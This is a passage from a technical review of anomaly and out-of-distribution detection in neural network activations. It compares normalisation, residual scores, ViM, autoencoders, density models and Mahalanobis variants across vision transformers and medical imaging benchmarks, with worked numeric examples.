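Sun and colleagues divide every activation vector by its length before computing distances, and found this essential for good results. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) recommend the same step for Mahalanobis distance, because they found that the lengths of activation vectors vary strongly, which contradicts the method's assumption that classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. Normalising improved detection consistently in their tests on 44 models.

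Normalisation assumes that length carries little information about anomalies, which is false for the circle. It moves the outlier at radius 1.3 onto the circle, where it has the same score as a normal point, and the centre can't be normalised because it has no direction. Janiak and colleagues make the step adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. The outlier moves in to radius 1.14 with β = 0.5 and out to 1.69 with β = −1, while the normal points stay where they are.

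### Distance from a flat subspace

A *residual score* assumes that normal activations lie near a flat subspace, such as a line or plane, and measures how far an input lies from it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first shift the origin so that each class score becomes a plain dot product without the constant *b_c*. They then find the *D* directions along which the training activations extend farthest from this origin, and collect the remaining directions as the columns of a matrix *R*. The score is

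$$\text{Residual}(h)=\lVert RR^\top h\rVert$$

No choice of *D* works for the circle. With *D* = 1, the best-fitting line is arbitrary because the variance is equal in all directions. If the line is horizontal, the top of the circle scores 1, while the centre and an outlier directly to the right both score 0. With *D* = 2, the subspace is the whole plane, so every point scores 0. If the circle lay in a space of three or more dimensions, the residual with *D* = 2 would flag any input outside the circle's plane.

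The residual from a fitted line also misses anomalies that lie between clusters. Suppose normal data form two tight clusters at −1 and 1 on a horizontal line, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. The fitted line runs through both clusters, so the empty midpoint has a residual of zero, lower than that of almost every normal point. A class-wise Gaussian gives the midpoint a score of 400, because it lies 20 standard deviations from each mean. A nearest-neighbour detector also flags it, because the closest normal point is roughly 0.85 away. All three methods flag a point 0.3 above one of the clusters.

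Residuals can reveal anomalies that class scores miss, because activations can vary in many directions without changing those scores. But a residual doesn't measure which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why residuals did worse on photographs of plants and animals, which differ only subtly from the normal classes.

Their method, ViM, combines the two kinds of information. It multiplies the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the score of an extra class, so that the anomaly score is the probability of this class:

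$$\text{ViM}(h)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,\text{Residual}(h)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}+e^{\alpha\,\text{Residual}(h)}}$$

Here *s_c* is the score of class *c*, and α is the average of the highest class score over the training images divided by their average residual. If these averages are 10 and 2, α is 5. An input with class scores of 10 and 2 then gets a ViM score of 0.12 if its residual is 1.6, and 0.99 if its residual is 3. An input whose highest class score and residual are both average scores about 0.5, so 0.5 would be a poor threshold. ViM still assumes a flat subspace, although a high class score can offset a moderate residual.

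### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

An autoencoder can represent curved surfaces. With an encoder *g* and a decoder *f*, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x-f(g(x))\rVert^2$$

where *n* is the number of coordinates of *x*, which can be an image or an activation vector. The method assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds normal data accurately and everything else poorly. Training enforces only the first half of this assumption, since it reduces the error on normal data without penalising accurate reconstruction elsewhere.

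Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can fail to give anomalies a high reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder, when fully trained, finds the same subspace as PCA. It returns any point in that subspace unchanged, however far the point lies from the data. If the normal data form two blobs and the model learns the line through their centers, the midpoint between the blobs and a point a thousand units along the line both have an error of zero.

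Autoencoders with ReLU units can also reconstruct inputs well far outside the data, because beyond a certain distance no more units switch on or off and the network acts as a linear function. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on points in a plane and found regions of near-perfect reconstruction both far outside the data and between two clusters. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, prevented the problem outside the data but still gave low errors between clusters.

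They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional code on MNIST images of 4, 5 and 7, and searched the space of codes for anomalies. One code produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. When they trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

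These images show that such failures exist, but not that they are common. The decoder produced them, so they were already among its possible outputs, where low errors are most likely. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures with ordinary inputs. In its version of the MNIST experiment, an autoencoder trained only on 4s, 5s and 7s rebuilt real images of the digit 1 well. In another test, a variational autoencoder trained on sharp photographs rebuilt strongly blurred ones with roughly one ninth of its error on sharp ones, presumably because blur removes the fine detail that the model cannot reproduce. Its AUROC for detecting blurred images was 0.13, so it usually ranked a blurred image as more normal than a sharp one.

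Yamaç and colleagues attribute the failure on digits to the gaps between groups of normal data. Suppose normal points lie on the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both axes must also reconstruct the rest of the plane, including the point (1, 1), which lies on neither axis. A non-linear autoencoder can represent only the two lines, but training on normal data does not force it to. An autoencoder with too few codes has the opposite problem. It keeps only what the groups have in common, so normal inputs get high errors.

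The proposed remedy adds distorted copies of normal inputs to the training and rewards outputs that are close to the clean original and far from the distorted copy. On MNIST, this alone raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. The proven guarantee covers only inputs near the distortions used in training.

### Codes with the same topology as the data

An autoencoder can also give normal data high errors because its codes have the wrong overall shape. For example, a circle has one intrinsic dimension, but a continuous encoder that gives each point a single number must give some pair of opposite points the same code. As a pair of opposite points makes half a turn, the points swap places and the difference between their codes changes sign, so at some position it must be zero. The decoder then gives both points the same output, so it can't reconstruct both accurately.

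Two opposite points then have the same code, so the decoder returns the same output for both. The points are 2 apart, so this output is at least 1 away from one of them, and that normal point looks at least as anomalous as the empty centre should. A code of two numbers avoids this problem, but the autoencoder can then return every point of the plane unchanged, including both anomalies.

*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the codes to a surface with the same topology as the normal data. If the normal data form a circle, the encoder produces two numbers and divides them by the length of the vector they form, so every code lies on a circle. The decoder can then return the nearest normal point, which moves the outlier by 0.3 and a point near the centre by almost 1. Normalising three numbers in the same way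 puts the codes on a sphere.

They tested the idea on simulated decays of the top quark, a heavy elementary particle. A top quark normally decays in two steps, and conservation of energy and momentum restricts the resulting momenta to a four-dimensional product of two spheres. The anomalies were single-step decays, whose momenta lie on a five-dimensional sphere. The table gives the average AUROC over ten training runs, for idealised data and for data that include the sprays of particles that quarks produce.

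| Codes | Idealised data | Data with particle sprays |
|---|---|---|
| Three, unrestricted | 0.845 | 0.694 |
| Four, unrestricted | 0.942 | 0.725 |
| Five, unrestricted | 0.870 | 0.549 |
| Product of two spheres | 0.947 | 0.732 |

The right topology had the best average in both columns, but its lead over four unrestricted codes was tiny, and on the more realistic data that lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. The number of dimensions mattered far more. Five unrestricted codes rebuilt normal data with about one ninth of the error of four codes but were much worse at detecting anomalies, so a lower error on normal data does not imply a better detector. The method also requires knowing the topology in advance, which is known from physics for particle decays but which nobody has established for photographs.

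### Anomalies in rare places on the surface

The centre of the circle and the point at radius 1.3 are *off-manifold* anomalies, because they lie away from the surface that contains the normal data. An *on-manifold* anomaly lies on that surface, but where normal data are rare, such as a point on one side of the ring that has 99% of its points near the top and bottom. An autoencoder that reconstructs the whole ring perfectly gives this point an error of zero, so its reconstruction error doesn't reveal the anomaly.

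Neighbour distance is larger for both kinds of anomaly but doesn't distinguish between them. If 1,000 training points include ten along the sides, and the sides make up half of the ring, a new point there is on average about 0.16 from its nearest neighbour. An off-manifold anomaly 0.16 from the crowded part gets the same score. The local outlier factor lowers the score on the sides, which helps if those inputs are merely unusual but hides them if they are the anomalies of interest, and the geometry alone is not enough to determine which they are.

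*Density models* address rarity directly by estimating the probability density *p* of normal data and using −log *p*(*x*) as the score. The Gaussian detectors above are simple density models. A *normalising flow* is a more flexible one, which uses an invertible function *T* to turn the data into a standard Gaussian:

$$\log p(x)=\log\mathcal{N}(T(x);0,I)+\log\lvert\det J_T(x)\rvert$$

The last term accounts for how much *T* stretches or compresses space around *x*. The method assumes that anomalies have low density and that the model estimates density well even where it has no data. Because *T* is continuous and invertible, a flow cannot leave an exact gap between clusters, just as a single image generator cannot. If the data lie exactly on a surface, their density there is infinite, so the model can always improve its fit by concentrating more tightly around the surface.

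High density also doesn't guarantee that an input is typical. In a standard Gaussian with 512 dimensions, almost all samples lie between 20 and 25 units from the mean. Density is highest at the mean, so an input there gets the most normal density score possible, even though almost no samples fall near it.

Ren and colleagues had earlier found that the raw density from deep generative models can fail at detection, so they used likelihood ratios. When they fitted flows to CIFAR-100 activations, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78. With Gaussians, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, so the flow's greater flexibility was no advantage here.

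Bouman and Heskes describe earlier autoencoders that combine the reconstruction error with a Mahalanobis distance or a Gaussian mixture in the space of codes. The reconstruction error can detect anomalies off the surface, and the score on the codes can detect those in rare places on it. The combination can still miss anomalies that the autoencoder rebuilds well and whose codes lie close to those of normal data, such as the mixture of a 0 and a 1, whose code lay on the border between the two digits.

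## Choosing a detector from the geometry of a vision model

A detector works best when normal activations have the shape it assumes, so one could choose a detector by measuring that shape in a trained network. This would not require examples of anomalies, which are often unavailable or unlike the ones that turn up later. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on image classifiers. They began with the simple rule that well-separated clusters make anomalies easier to detect.

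### Separated clusters and detection

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods. The first was ordinary cross-entropy. The second was *supervised contrastive learning*, which makes activations similar for images with the same label and dissimilar for images with different labels. The third was *SimCLR*, a self-supervised method that makes activations similar for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar for different images.

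Supervised contrastive learning separated the classes best, cross-entropy separated them reasonably well, and SimCLR left them overlapping, as measured by a relative of the silhouette score. When the supervised contrastive activations were divided into ten clusters without labels, about 90% of the images in a typical cluster belonged to one class.

Detection performance did not follow this order. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, SimCLR did very well with a single Gaussian for all the data. This is plausible because overlapping classes leave few gaps inside a single ellipsoid. When the two datasets were swapped, plain cross-entropy did best, using the cosine similarity between an activation and the nearest class mean.

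Cluster sizes were no better as a guide. A single threshold usually worked slightly better than a separate one for each cluster, even though the largest cluster had almost 2.5 times the radius of the smallest. On the smaller ResNet-18, SimCLR beat both supervised methods. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner and not even a solid trend, yet".

### Twenty scores on near and far anomalies

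Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used more scores and a finer description of the geometry to look for a trend. The May 2026 version of their study compares 20 scores on 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers. The normal data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 labeled by its 20 official groups, and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

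They sorted the anomalies into near, mid and far by their distance from the normal data in the activations of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For CIFAR-10, the near anomalies came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid ones were images of house numbers and several sets of small scene pictures, and the far ones were photographs of places and textures.

Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a detector wrongly accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. They then ranked the scores and grouped those they could not statistically distinguish from the best. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

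| Inputs to detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified normal images | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Near anomalies | Energy, highest class score | No single family |
| Mid anomalies | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error of kernel PCA |
| Far anomalies | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

*Energy* is a smoothed version of the highest class score. *CTM* is the cosine of the angle between an activation vector and the closest class's weight vector, which serves as a prototype of the class. *fDBD* is the activation's average distance to the boundaries with other classes, divided by its distance from the overall mean. *NNGuide* multiplies the energy score by the activation's similarity to nearby training activations. *Kernel PCA* is a version of PCA that can follow curved surfaces, and *pNML* estimates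 how easily the last layer could learn any label for the input.

The change on VGG-13 from energy to CTM probably comes from the length of the activation vectors. Suppose the class weights have length 1. A normal activation of length 10 at 30 degrees from its class's weight vector gets a class score of 8.7. An anomaly of length 20 at 60 degrees gets a score of 10, so it looks more normal. CTM ignores length, so it gives the normal activation 0.87 and the anomaly 0.5. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that far anomalies more often have unusual lengths.

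Neural collapse could explain the difference between the two columns, but it cannot explain this change, because the network and its normal activations stay the same regardless of the anomalies.

### Compactness and alignment

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly found that stronger collapse favours prototype and boundary scores such as CTM and fDBD, while weaker collapse favours scores based on gradients or on distance from a fitted manifold. They described each network with eight measures of collapse, which cover how compact the classes are, how the class means and weights are spaced, and how well the means align with the weights.

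The transformers showed weaker collapse than VGG-13 mainly in the alignment between class weights and class means. This alignment can be measured as the cosine between the full set of weights and the full set of means, which is 1 for a perfect match. On the three CIFAR tasks, the published values give cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 but only 0.37 to 0.57 for the transformers. The transformers' ratio of within-class to between-class variation was only about 1.5 times that of VGG-13. CTM uses the weight vectors as prototypes, so it should perform worse when normal activations lie in other directions.

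Alignment also explains CTM's weakness on CIFAR-100 with VGG-13 better than compactness does. The weights and means were less aligned for CIFAR-100 than for the other three VGG-13 tasks. The paper attributes the weakness to a lack of compactness, but its table gives CIFAR-100 a lower within-class ratio than CIFAR-10.

To test the link statistically, they computed how much every pair of model configurations differed in collapse measures and in detector rankings. The correlation between the two differences was 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.59 for the transformers. Shuffling the configurations rarely produced correlations as high (p ≤ 0.004).

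The correlation may reflect the datasets more than the collapse. In three of the four groups, the best single predictor was how far the angles between class weights deviate from even spacing. For VGG-13, this deviation averaged 0.25 with 10 classes, 0.14 with 20, and 0.07 with 100 or 200. The deviation therefore nearly identifies the dataset, and the best detector could depend on the dataset for other reasons. A cleaner test would be to train networks on one dataset for different lengths of time, so that collapse varied while the images and number of classes stayed fixed.

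The correlation is weakest for Deep Gamblers, a training method that lets the classifier abstain for a fixed reward. With this method, Mahalanobis distance and the residual score were also among the best detectors on some far anomalies, even though the average collapse measures were similar to those of the other training methods. The ranking must therefore depend partly on something the eight measures don't capture.

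### A shortlist for an unseen network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the measures to choose detectors. For each of the 20 scores, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether that score belongs to the winning group. The inputs were the eight collapse measures, the normal dataset, and whether the anomalies were near, mid or far. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13 and applied them unchanged to 56 ResNet-18 networks.

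The predictor returns every score with a probability above one half, usually four to seven scores. *Regret* is the gap in AUGRC between the best score on this shortlist and the best of all 20. The table uses CTM, the strongest single score, as the baseline.

| Anomalies | Regret, predicted shortlist | Regret, always CTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
| Mid | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
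| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

The predictor also beat other fixed choices, with significant differences in 49 of 54 comparisons. It did worse than a fixed choice in one setting, where it could use only scores computed from the classifier's output and the anomalies were far (4.99 against 3.77).

These reductions exaggerate the value of measuring collapse, because they are calculated from only the best score on the shortlist. A user with no anomalies to test on would not know which score that is. A random shortlist of five contains the best of 20 scores 25% of the time, compared with 5% for a single random pick. A fairer baseline would be a fixed shortlist of the same length.

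Another useful baseline would be a lookup table of the scores that won on VGG-13 for each dataset and distance, ignoring collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the dataset's name from the inputs, which raised regret only to 1.45, 1.44 and 0.40. They infer that the collapse measures provide most of the useful information. But if those measures nearly identify the dataset, removing its name takes away little information.

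Users can apply the predictor to a new network without example anomalies, but they must specify how distant the anomalies will be. They also need several networks with the same architecture, because the method standardises each collapse measure by its mean and spread within an architecture.

### Mahalanobis distance across pretrained transformers

Janiak and colleagues used only Mahalanobis scores and varied the network. They tested pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet against anomalies from five other image collections, and reported the share of anomalies missed at 95% recall (the false-positive rate).

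With the plain class-wise distance, the average miss rate ranged from 25% to 57% across networks. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to the miss rate, since two networks with accuracies of 83.5% and 83.6% missed 43% and 25% of anomalies, respectively. The relative distance cut the worst network's miss rate from 57% to 37%, but raised the rate for DINOv2, a self-supervised model, from 34% to 41%.

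They looked for a property of the normal activations that would track these differences and settled on a product of two numbers. One is the local intrinsic dimension *m*, which they estimated from 50 nearest neighbours and averaged over images. The other describes how the variation within classes is spread over directions. If λ_i is the *i*-th largest variance within classes, they fit a straight line to its logarithm,

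$$\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i$$

and multiply the size of the slope by the dimension to get *m*|*s*|.

Suppose a layer has 768 units and a local dimension of 20. With a slope of −0.01, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so the variance falls about 2,100-fold from the first direction to the last. The product of the local dimension and the size of the slope is 0.2. With a slope of −0.005, the variance falls about 46-fold and the product is 0.1. Across networks, a lower product went with fewer missed anomalies for the class-wise, relative and global versions of the distance.

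Janiak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which networks with a low local dimension need very compact classes, while those with a high local dimension can have looser ones. The formula doesn't quite fit that description, because at any given dimension it favours a shallower slope, which they take to mean less compact classes.

The analysis of the score itself is more convincing. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of a deviation from the class mean, multiplied by a factor that depends on the deviation's direction. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of length 1 scores 1 along the first and 100 along the second. This weighting is correct for exactly Gaussian data with known variances, because typical deviations along the second direction are ten times shorter. With real activations, a small error in the estimated variance of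 a low-variance direction can change the score greatly, and a steep slope means there are many such directions.

The product is a weak way to compare networks because the slope depends on the number of units. If the variance falls by the same total factor in layers of 384 and 1,024 units, the slope is about 2.7 times steeper in the smaller layer. Small and large transformers have these widths, so part of the correlation could reflect model size. The estimated dimension also may not equal any true dimension, though this matters less for a number that only has to track performance.

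### Radial scaling

Janiak and colleagues also changed the activations before fitting the Gaussians, using their adjustable normalisation with the power β. This *radial scaling* keeps each vector's direction and changes its length from *r* to *r*^(1−β). The table shows the effect on vectors of lengths 20 and 30.

| β | New lengths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 400 and 900 | Larger relative difference |
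| 0 | 20 and 30 | No change |
| 0.5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | Smaller relative difference |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | No difference in length |
| 2 | 0.050 and 0.033 | The longer vector becomes the shorter one |

To choose β without using anomalies, they compute the product *m*|*s*| on normal data for values of β between −2 and 2 and take the most pronounced turning point inside that range. This is usually a maximum, even though networks with a lower product detect anomalies better. They argue that a pattern across networks need not hold across different scalings of one network.

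That is true, but it leaves the rule without much theoretical support. They connect the rule to the stability of the score, meaning how little its logarithm varies among normal images. A formula with three coefficients, fitted separately to each network, ranked the values of β by this variation, but its median rank correlation with the actual order was only 0.54. The best β for a network also differed between collections of anomalies, so no choice based on normal data alone could be best for all of them.

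The rule therefore has to be justified by its results. The table gives average miss rates in per cent for the 12 networks in the study's main comparison and for all 21 networks. NINCO is a collection of images that people checked to make sure none show ImageNet classes.

| Score | 12 networks | 21 networks | 21 networks, NINCO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 53.0 | 49.6 | 63.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
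| ViM | 38.2 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Mahalanobis, β = 1 | 36.0 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.3 | 37.2 | 44.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.8 | 37.3 | 41.8 |

Radially scaled Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on 20 of the 21 networks. It beat ViM much less consistently, winning on ten of the 12 networks in the main comparison but losing on seven of the other nine, and the two methods' averages over all 21 differ by only half a point. On one of those nine, a network fine-tuned on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, ViM missed 33% of anomalies and the scaled distance missed 51%.

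Dividing every vector by its length (β = 1) lowered the average miss rate on the 21 networks by 2.8 points, and choosing β lowered it by another 0.4. The chosen value beat β = 1 on 13 networks, tied on two and lost on six. Someone who wants a simple procedure can therefore use β = 1 with only a slightly higher average miss rate.

### Gaussians without full collapse

Mahalanobis distance was rarely the best score in the first study and had the lowest average in the second, but the two results may not conflict. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the plain version, which also did worse than ViM on the full set of 21 networks. Both studies found that scores based on residuals did well on transformers and that no single score overcame the large differences between networks.

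The collapse measures describe where class means and weights lie and how compact classes are relative to the distance between them. The product *m*|*s*| describes how the remaining variation within classes spreads over directions. A network with well-separated, fairly compact classes can have either a steep or a shallow slope, so one measurement can't replace the other.

Class-wise Gaussians do not need full collapse, because they model the variation that collapse would remove. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An anomaly 1 unit from the mean in the thin direction is closer to the mean than most normal images, so a nearest-centroid detector would miss it. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100, compared with an average of 2 for normal images. If the class shrank to a point, the covariance matrix would have no inverse, but distance to the mean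 would be enough.

The method needs classes to have roughly the same shape and anomalies to fall outside it. *MahaVar* (2026) adds that the geometric patterns of collapse appear well before collapse is complete, so class means can be far apart while classes still have some width. Many of the ImageNet transformers could not reach full collapse anyway, because evenly spaced means for 1,000 classes require 999 dimensions and a transformer of the common "base" size has only 768 units.

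### Experiments that change the geometry

Correlations across networks cannot show that a geometric property causes good detection, since networks that differ in geometry also differ in size, data and training. Several experiments change the geometry on purpose. Radial scaling, for example, changes the lengths of activation vectors while keeping the network and images the same. The results show that these lengths affect Mahalanobis distance, but provide little evidence about collapse.

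Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected activations onto their leading principal components before scoring them. On convolutional networks, Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons but was still not in the top-performing groups. On transformers, projecting onto the components of the predicted class worked better for some scores, notably one based on gradients. They attribute the difference to collapse, since a single subspace is enough when all classes are compact. Projection discards information as well as changing the shape of the activations, so the improvement could also come from removing noise.

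In the most direct test of compactness, tighter clusters made OOD detection worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports this result for training with CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each activation and its class centre. Dividing activations by their length and applying Mahalanobis distance to several layers worked better. CenterLoss probably hurt detection because it also removes variation that would distinguish anomalies from normal images. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) makes the related argument that collapse concentrates variance in the directions that separate classes, so detectors miss simple differences in other directions.

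Researchers disagree about what earlier experiments showed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites 2022 work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that normalising activations causes early collapse and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that nearly collapsed activations make anomalies harder to separate, and that normalisation partly corrects this. In both accounts normalisation helps, which matches the results for β = 1.

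Stronger collapse can favour CTM over other scores even while making every score perform worse. The central finding of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier is about which detector to choose for a given network, but it gives no reason to train a network towards collapse.

### Other anomalies and other networks

The choice of anomalies can matter more than the choice of detector. With one transformer that Janiak and colleagues tested, plain Mahalanobis distance missed 14% of the anomalies from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but 83% of those from SSB-Hard, whose categories resemble ImageNet's. ViM did worse than nearest neighbours on NINCO, another set of anomalies, although it did much better on average.

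The division into near, mid and far also affects the conclusions. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the more common division into near and far, the same detectors performed best in both groups for VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, so the change from energy to CTM disappeared. They also placed house numbers in the middle group for the CIFAR tasks, which is debatable because house numbers are the farthest dataset on one of their four distance measures.

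Pretraining also makes the meaning of "out of distribution" less clear. The transformers were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes TinyImageNet, before they were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They had therefore already trained on images like TinyImageNet's, even though those images fell outside the classifier's labels.

The shortlist predictor has passed one test of transfer to a new architecture, from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, both convolutional networks trained on small images. It is very unlikely to work on transformers in its present form, because it standardises the collapse measures within each architecture. An average transformer and an average VGG-13 would therefore have identical standardised values and, for the same dataset and distance, get the same shortlist, although different scores perform best on them.

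## Detection in medical, industrial and language-model data

Detectors that work well on photographs may not suit data with fewer classes and subtler anomalies. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) examined this for medical images, comparing 24 anomaly scores on three benchmarks built from 14 datasets. All the scores work on an already trained classifier.

| Benchmark | Normal images | Classes | Near anomalies |
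|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Cells from one type of tumour | Dividing cells, lookalikes, neither | Other types of tumour, in people and dogs |
| PhaKIR | Smoke-free frames from gallbladder operations | Ten instruments, no instrument | Other instruments, mostly in other operations |
| OASIS-3 | MRI brain scans | Healthy, Alzheimer's disease | Strokes, tumours and CT scans |

Each benchmark also has far anomalies, such as heart scans for the brain classifier. Other images in each benchmark have the same labels but a different scanner, MRI setting or amount of smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues ranked the scores by their AUROC on near anomalies, and the next table gives this AUROC for nine of the scores.

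| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Residual | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| fDBD | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
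| Highest class probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the medical benchmarks, Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on activations did much better than scores based only on the classifier's output. They found the opposite with ImageNet as the normal data, so the rankings from photographs did not carry over to medical images. ViM, which combines both kinds of information, came closest to working on both, averaging 0.81 on the medical benchmarks and 0.72 on ImageNet. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it still missed about 49% of the near medical anomalies. The ranking on photographs also varies, since nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance beat the highest class score on the pretrained transformers that Janiak and colleagues tested.

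Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical activations may be less fragmented than those of photographs, which would suit anomaly scores based on activations. They did not measure the shape of the activations, but cite the small number of classes in medical datasets and the lower variation in pixel brightness, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in MIDOG and PhaKIR and 0.23 in ImageNet. Variation in brightness is a poor guide to clusters, because lowering the contrast of every photograph would reduce it without merging any groups.

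### Few classes, few directions

The number of classes could explain much of the reversal without any difference in shape. Class probabilities depend only on differences between class scores, so with two classes, any anomaly score based on them depends on only one direction in activation space. On OASIS-3, which has two classes, three such scores have identical AUROCs on each of the three kinds of test data, as expected if they rank the scans in the same order.

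Relative Mahalanobis distance has a similar limit. The covariance of all normal data is the sum of the covariance within classes, Σ_W, and the covariance between class means, Σ_B. With *C* classes, Σ_B extends in at most *C* − 1 directions. The method subtracts the global distance from the class-wise one, which cancels everything except terms that depend on *C* − 1 weighted sums of the activations, or just one weighted sum when there are two classes.

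The benchmark results fit this account. The subtraction lowered the AUROC by 0.24 with two classes, 0.11 with three and 0.09 with eleven, compared with the plain distance. A direct test would be to train classifiers on 2, 10 and 100 ImageNet classes and test them all on the same anomalies.

Scores based on the classifier's output also fail when anomalies resemble one class. In PhaKIR, the classifier labelled many robotic instruments from pig operations "grasper", with an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% for the normal frames it labelled "grasper". The activations of these instruments lay mostly near the grasper class.

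### Scanners, pacemakers and the choice of layer

The best anomaly score in the benchmark adds up Mahalanobis distances from many layers, with weights that a logistic regression learns from normal images and examples of the anomalies. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its average of 0.96 is potentially misleading, because early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner. The score almost perfectly separated one set of canine tumour cells, which also came from a different scanner and hospital than the normal cells. It did much worse on another type of human tumour that came from the same scanner and hospital as the normal cells. A hospital that wants to detect unfamiliar diseases on its own scanner should expect results closer to those for the human tumour.

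The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also reports that Mahalanobis methods in general tend to do well when the imaging context changes and poorly when the content does.

The best layer also depends on the anomaly. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays that showed no medical devices, then used X-rays with pacemakers as anomalies. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.57 at the last hidden layer and 0.75 at the best layer. When they trained on men's X-rays and used women's as anomalies, the values were 0.56 and 0.72, and a different layer was best.

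The best layers were identified by testing on the anomalies, so a user without examples could not count on scores of 0.75 or 0.72. Adding the distances from all layers except the last hidden one, with equal weights, gave 0.71 for pacemakers and 0.70 for sex. Learned weights were less dependable. In a test with artificial marks on the X-rays, the weights that worked best for a grey square made a white ring harder to detect.

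Once a classifier can recognise fluid, it does not need to keep information about pacemakers, and neural collapse would remove much of that information from the last layer. This would explain the low values there, but Anthony and Kamnitsas did not measure how compact the classes were. Their results do show that the shape of the penultimate activations is not enough to choose a detector if another layer holds the useful information.

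### Tumour detection with overlapping codes

Detection can also work when the activations show no clusters that match the labels. In *In-Batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in an Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task*, Githinji, Gul and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on brain scans without tumours and used its reconstruction error to find tumours. Their network adjusts each scan's code using the codes of the most similar scans in a batch of 16.

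| Similar scans used | Silhouette score of the codes | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 12 | −0.04 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Average precision is the share of flagged scans that show a tumour, averaged over thresholds. It rose by 0.16 with 12 similar scans, although the silhouette score stayed below zero.

These silhouette scores appear to compare healthy scans with tumour scans, so they may not describe the shape of the healthy data alone. Tumours can also be easy to detect even when the score is negative. Suppose healthy codes form a tight group and tumour codes lie 1 unit away in many different directions, almost at right angles to each other. Each tumour code is about 1.41 from the other tumour codes but 1 from the healthy group, so its silhouette score is about −0.29. Distance from the healthy group would still identify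 every tumour.

Githinji and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell healthy codes from tumour codes. Using six similar scans raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.80, but the AUROC of the reconstruction error stayed at 0.84. Making the codes much easier to separate didn't improve detection because the reconstruction error compares pixels and doesn't use distances between codes.

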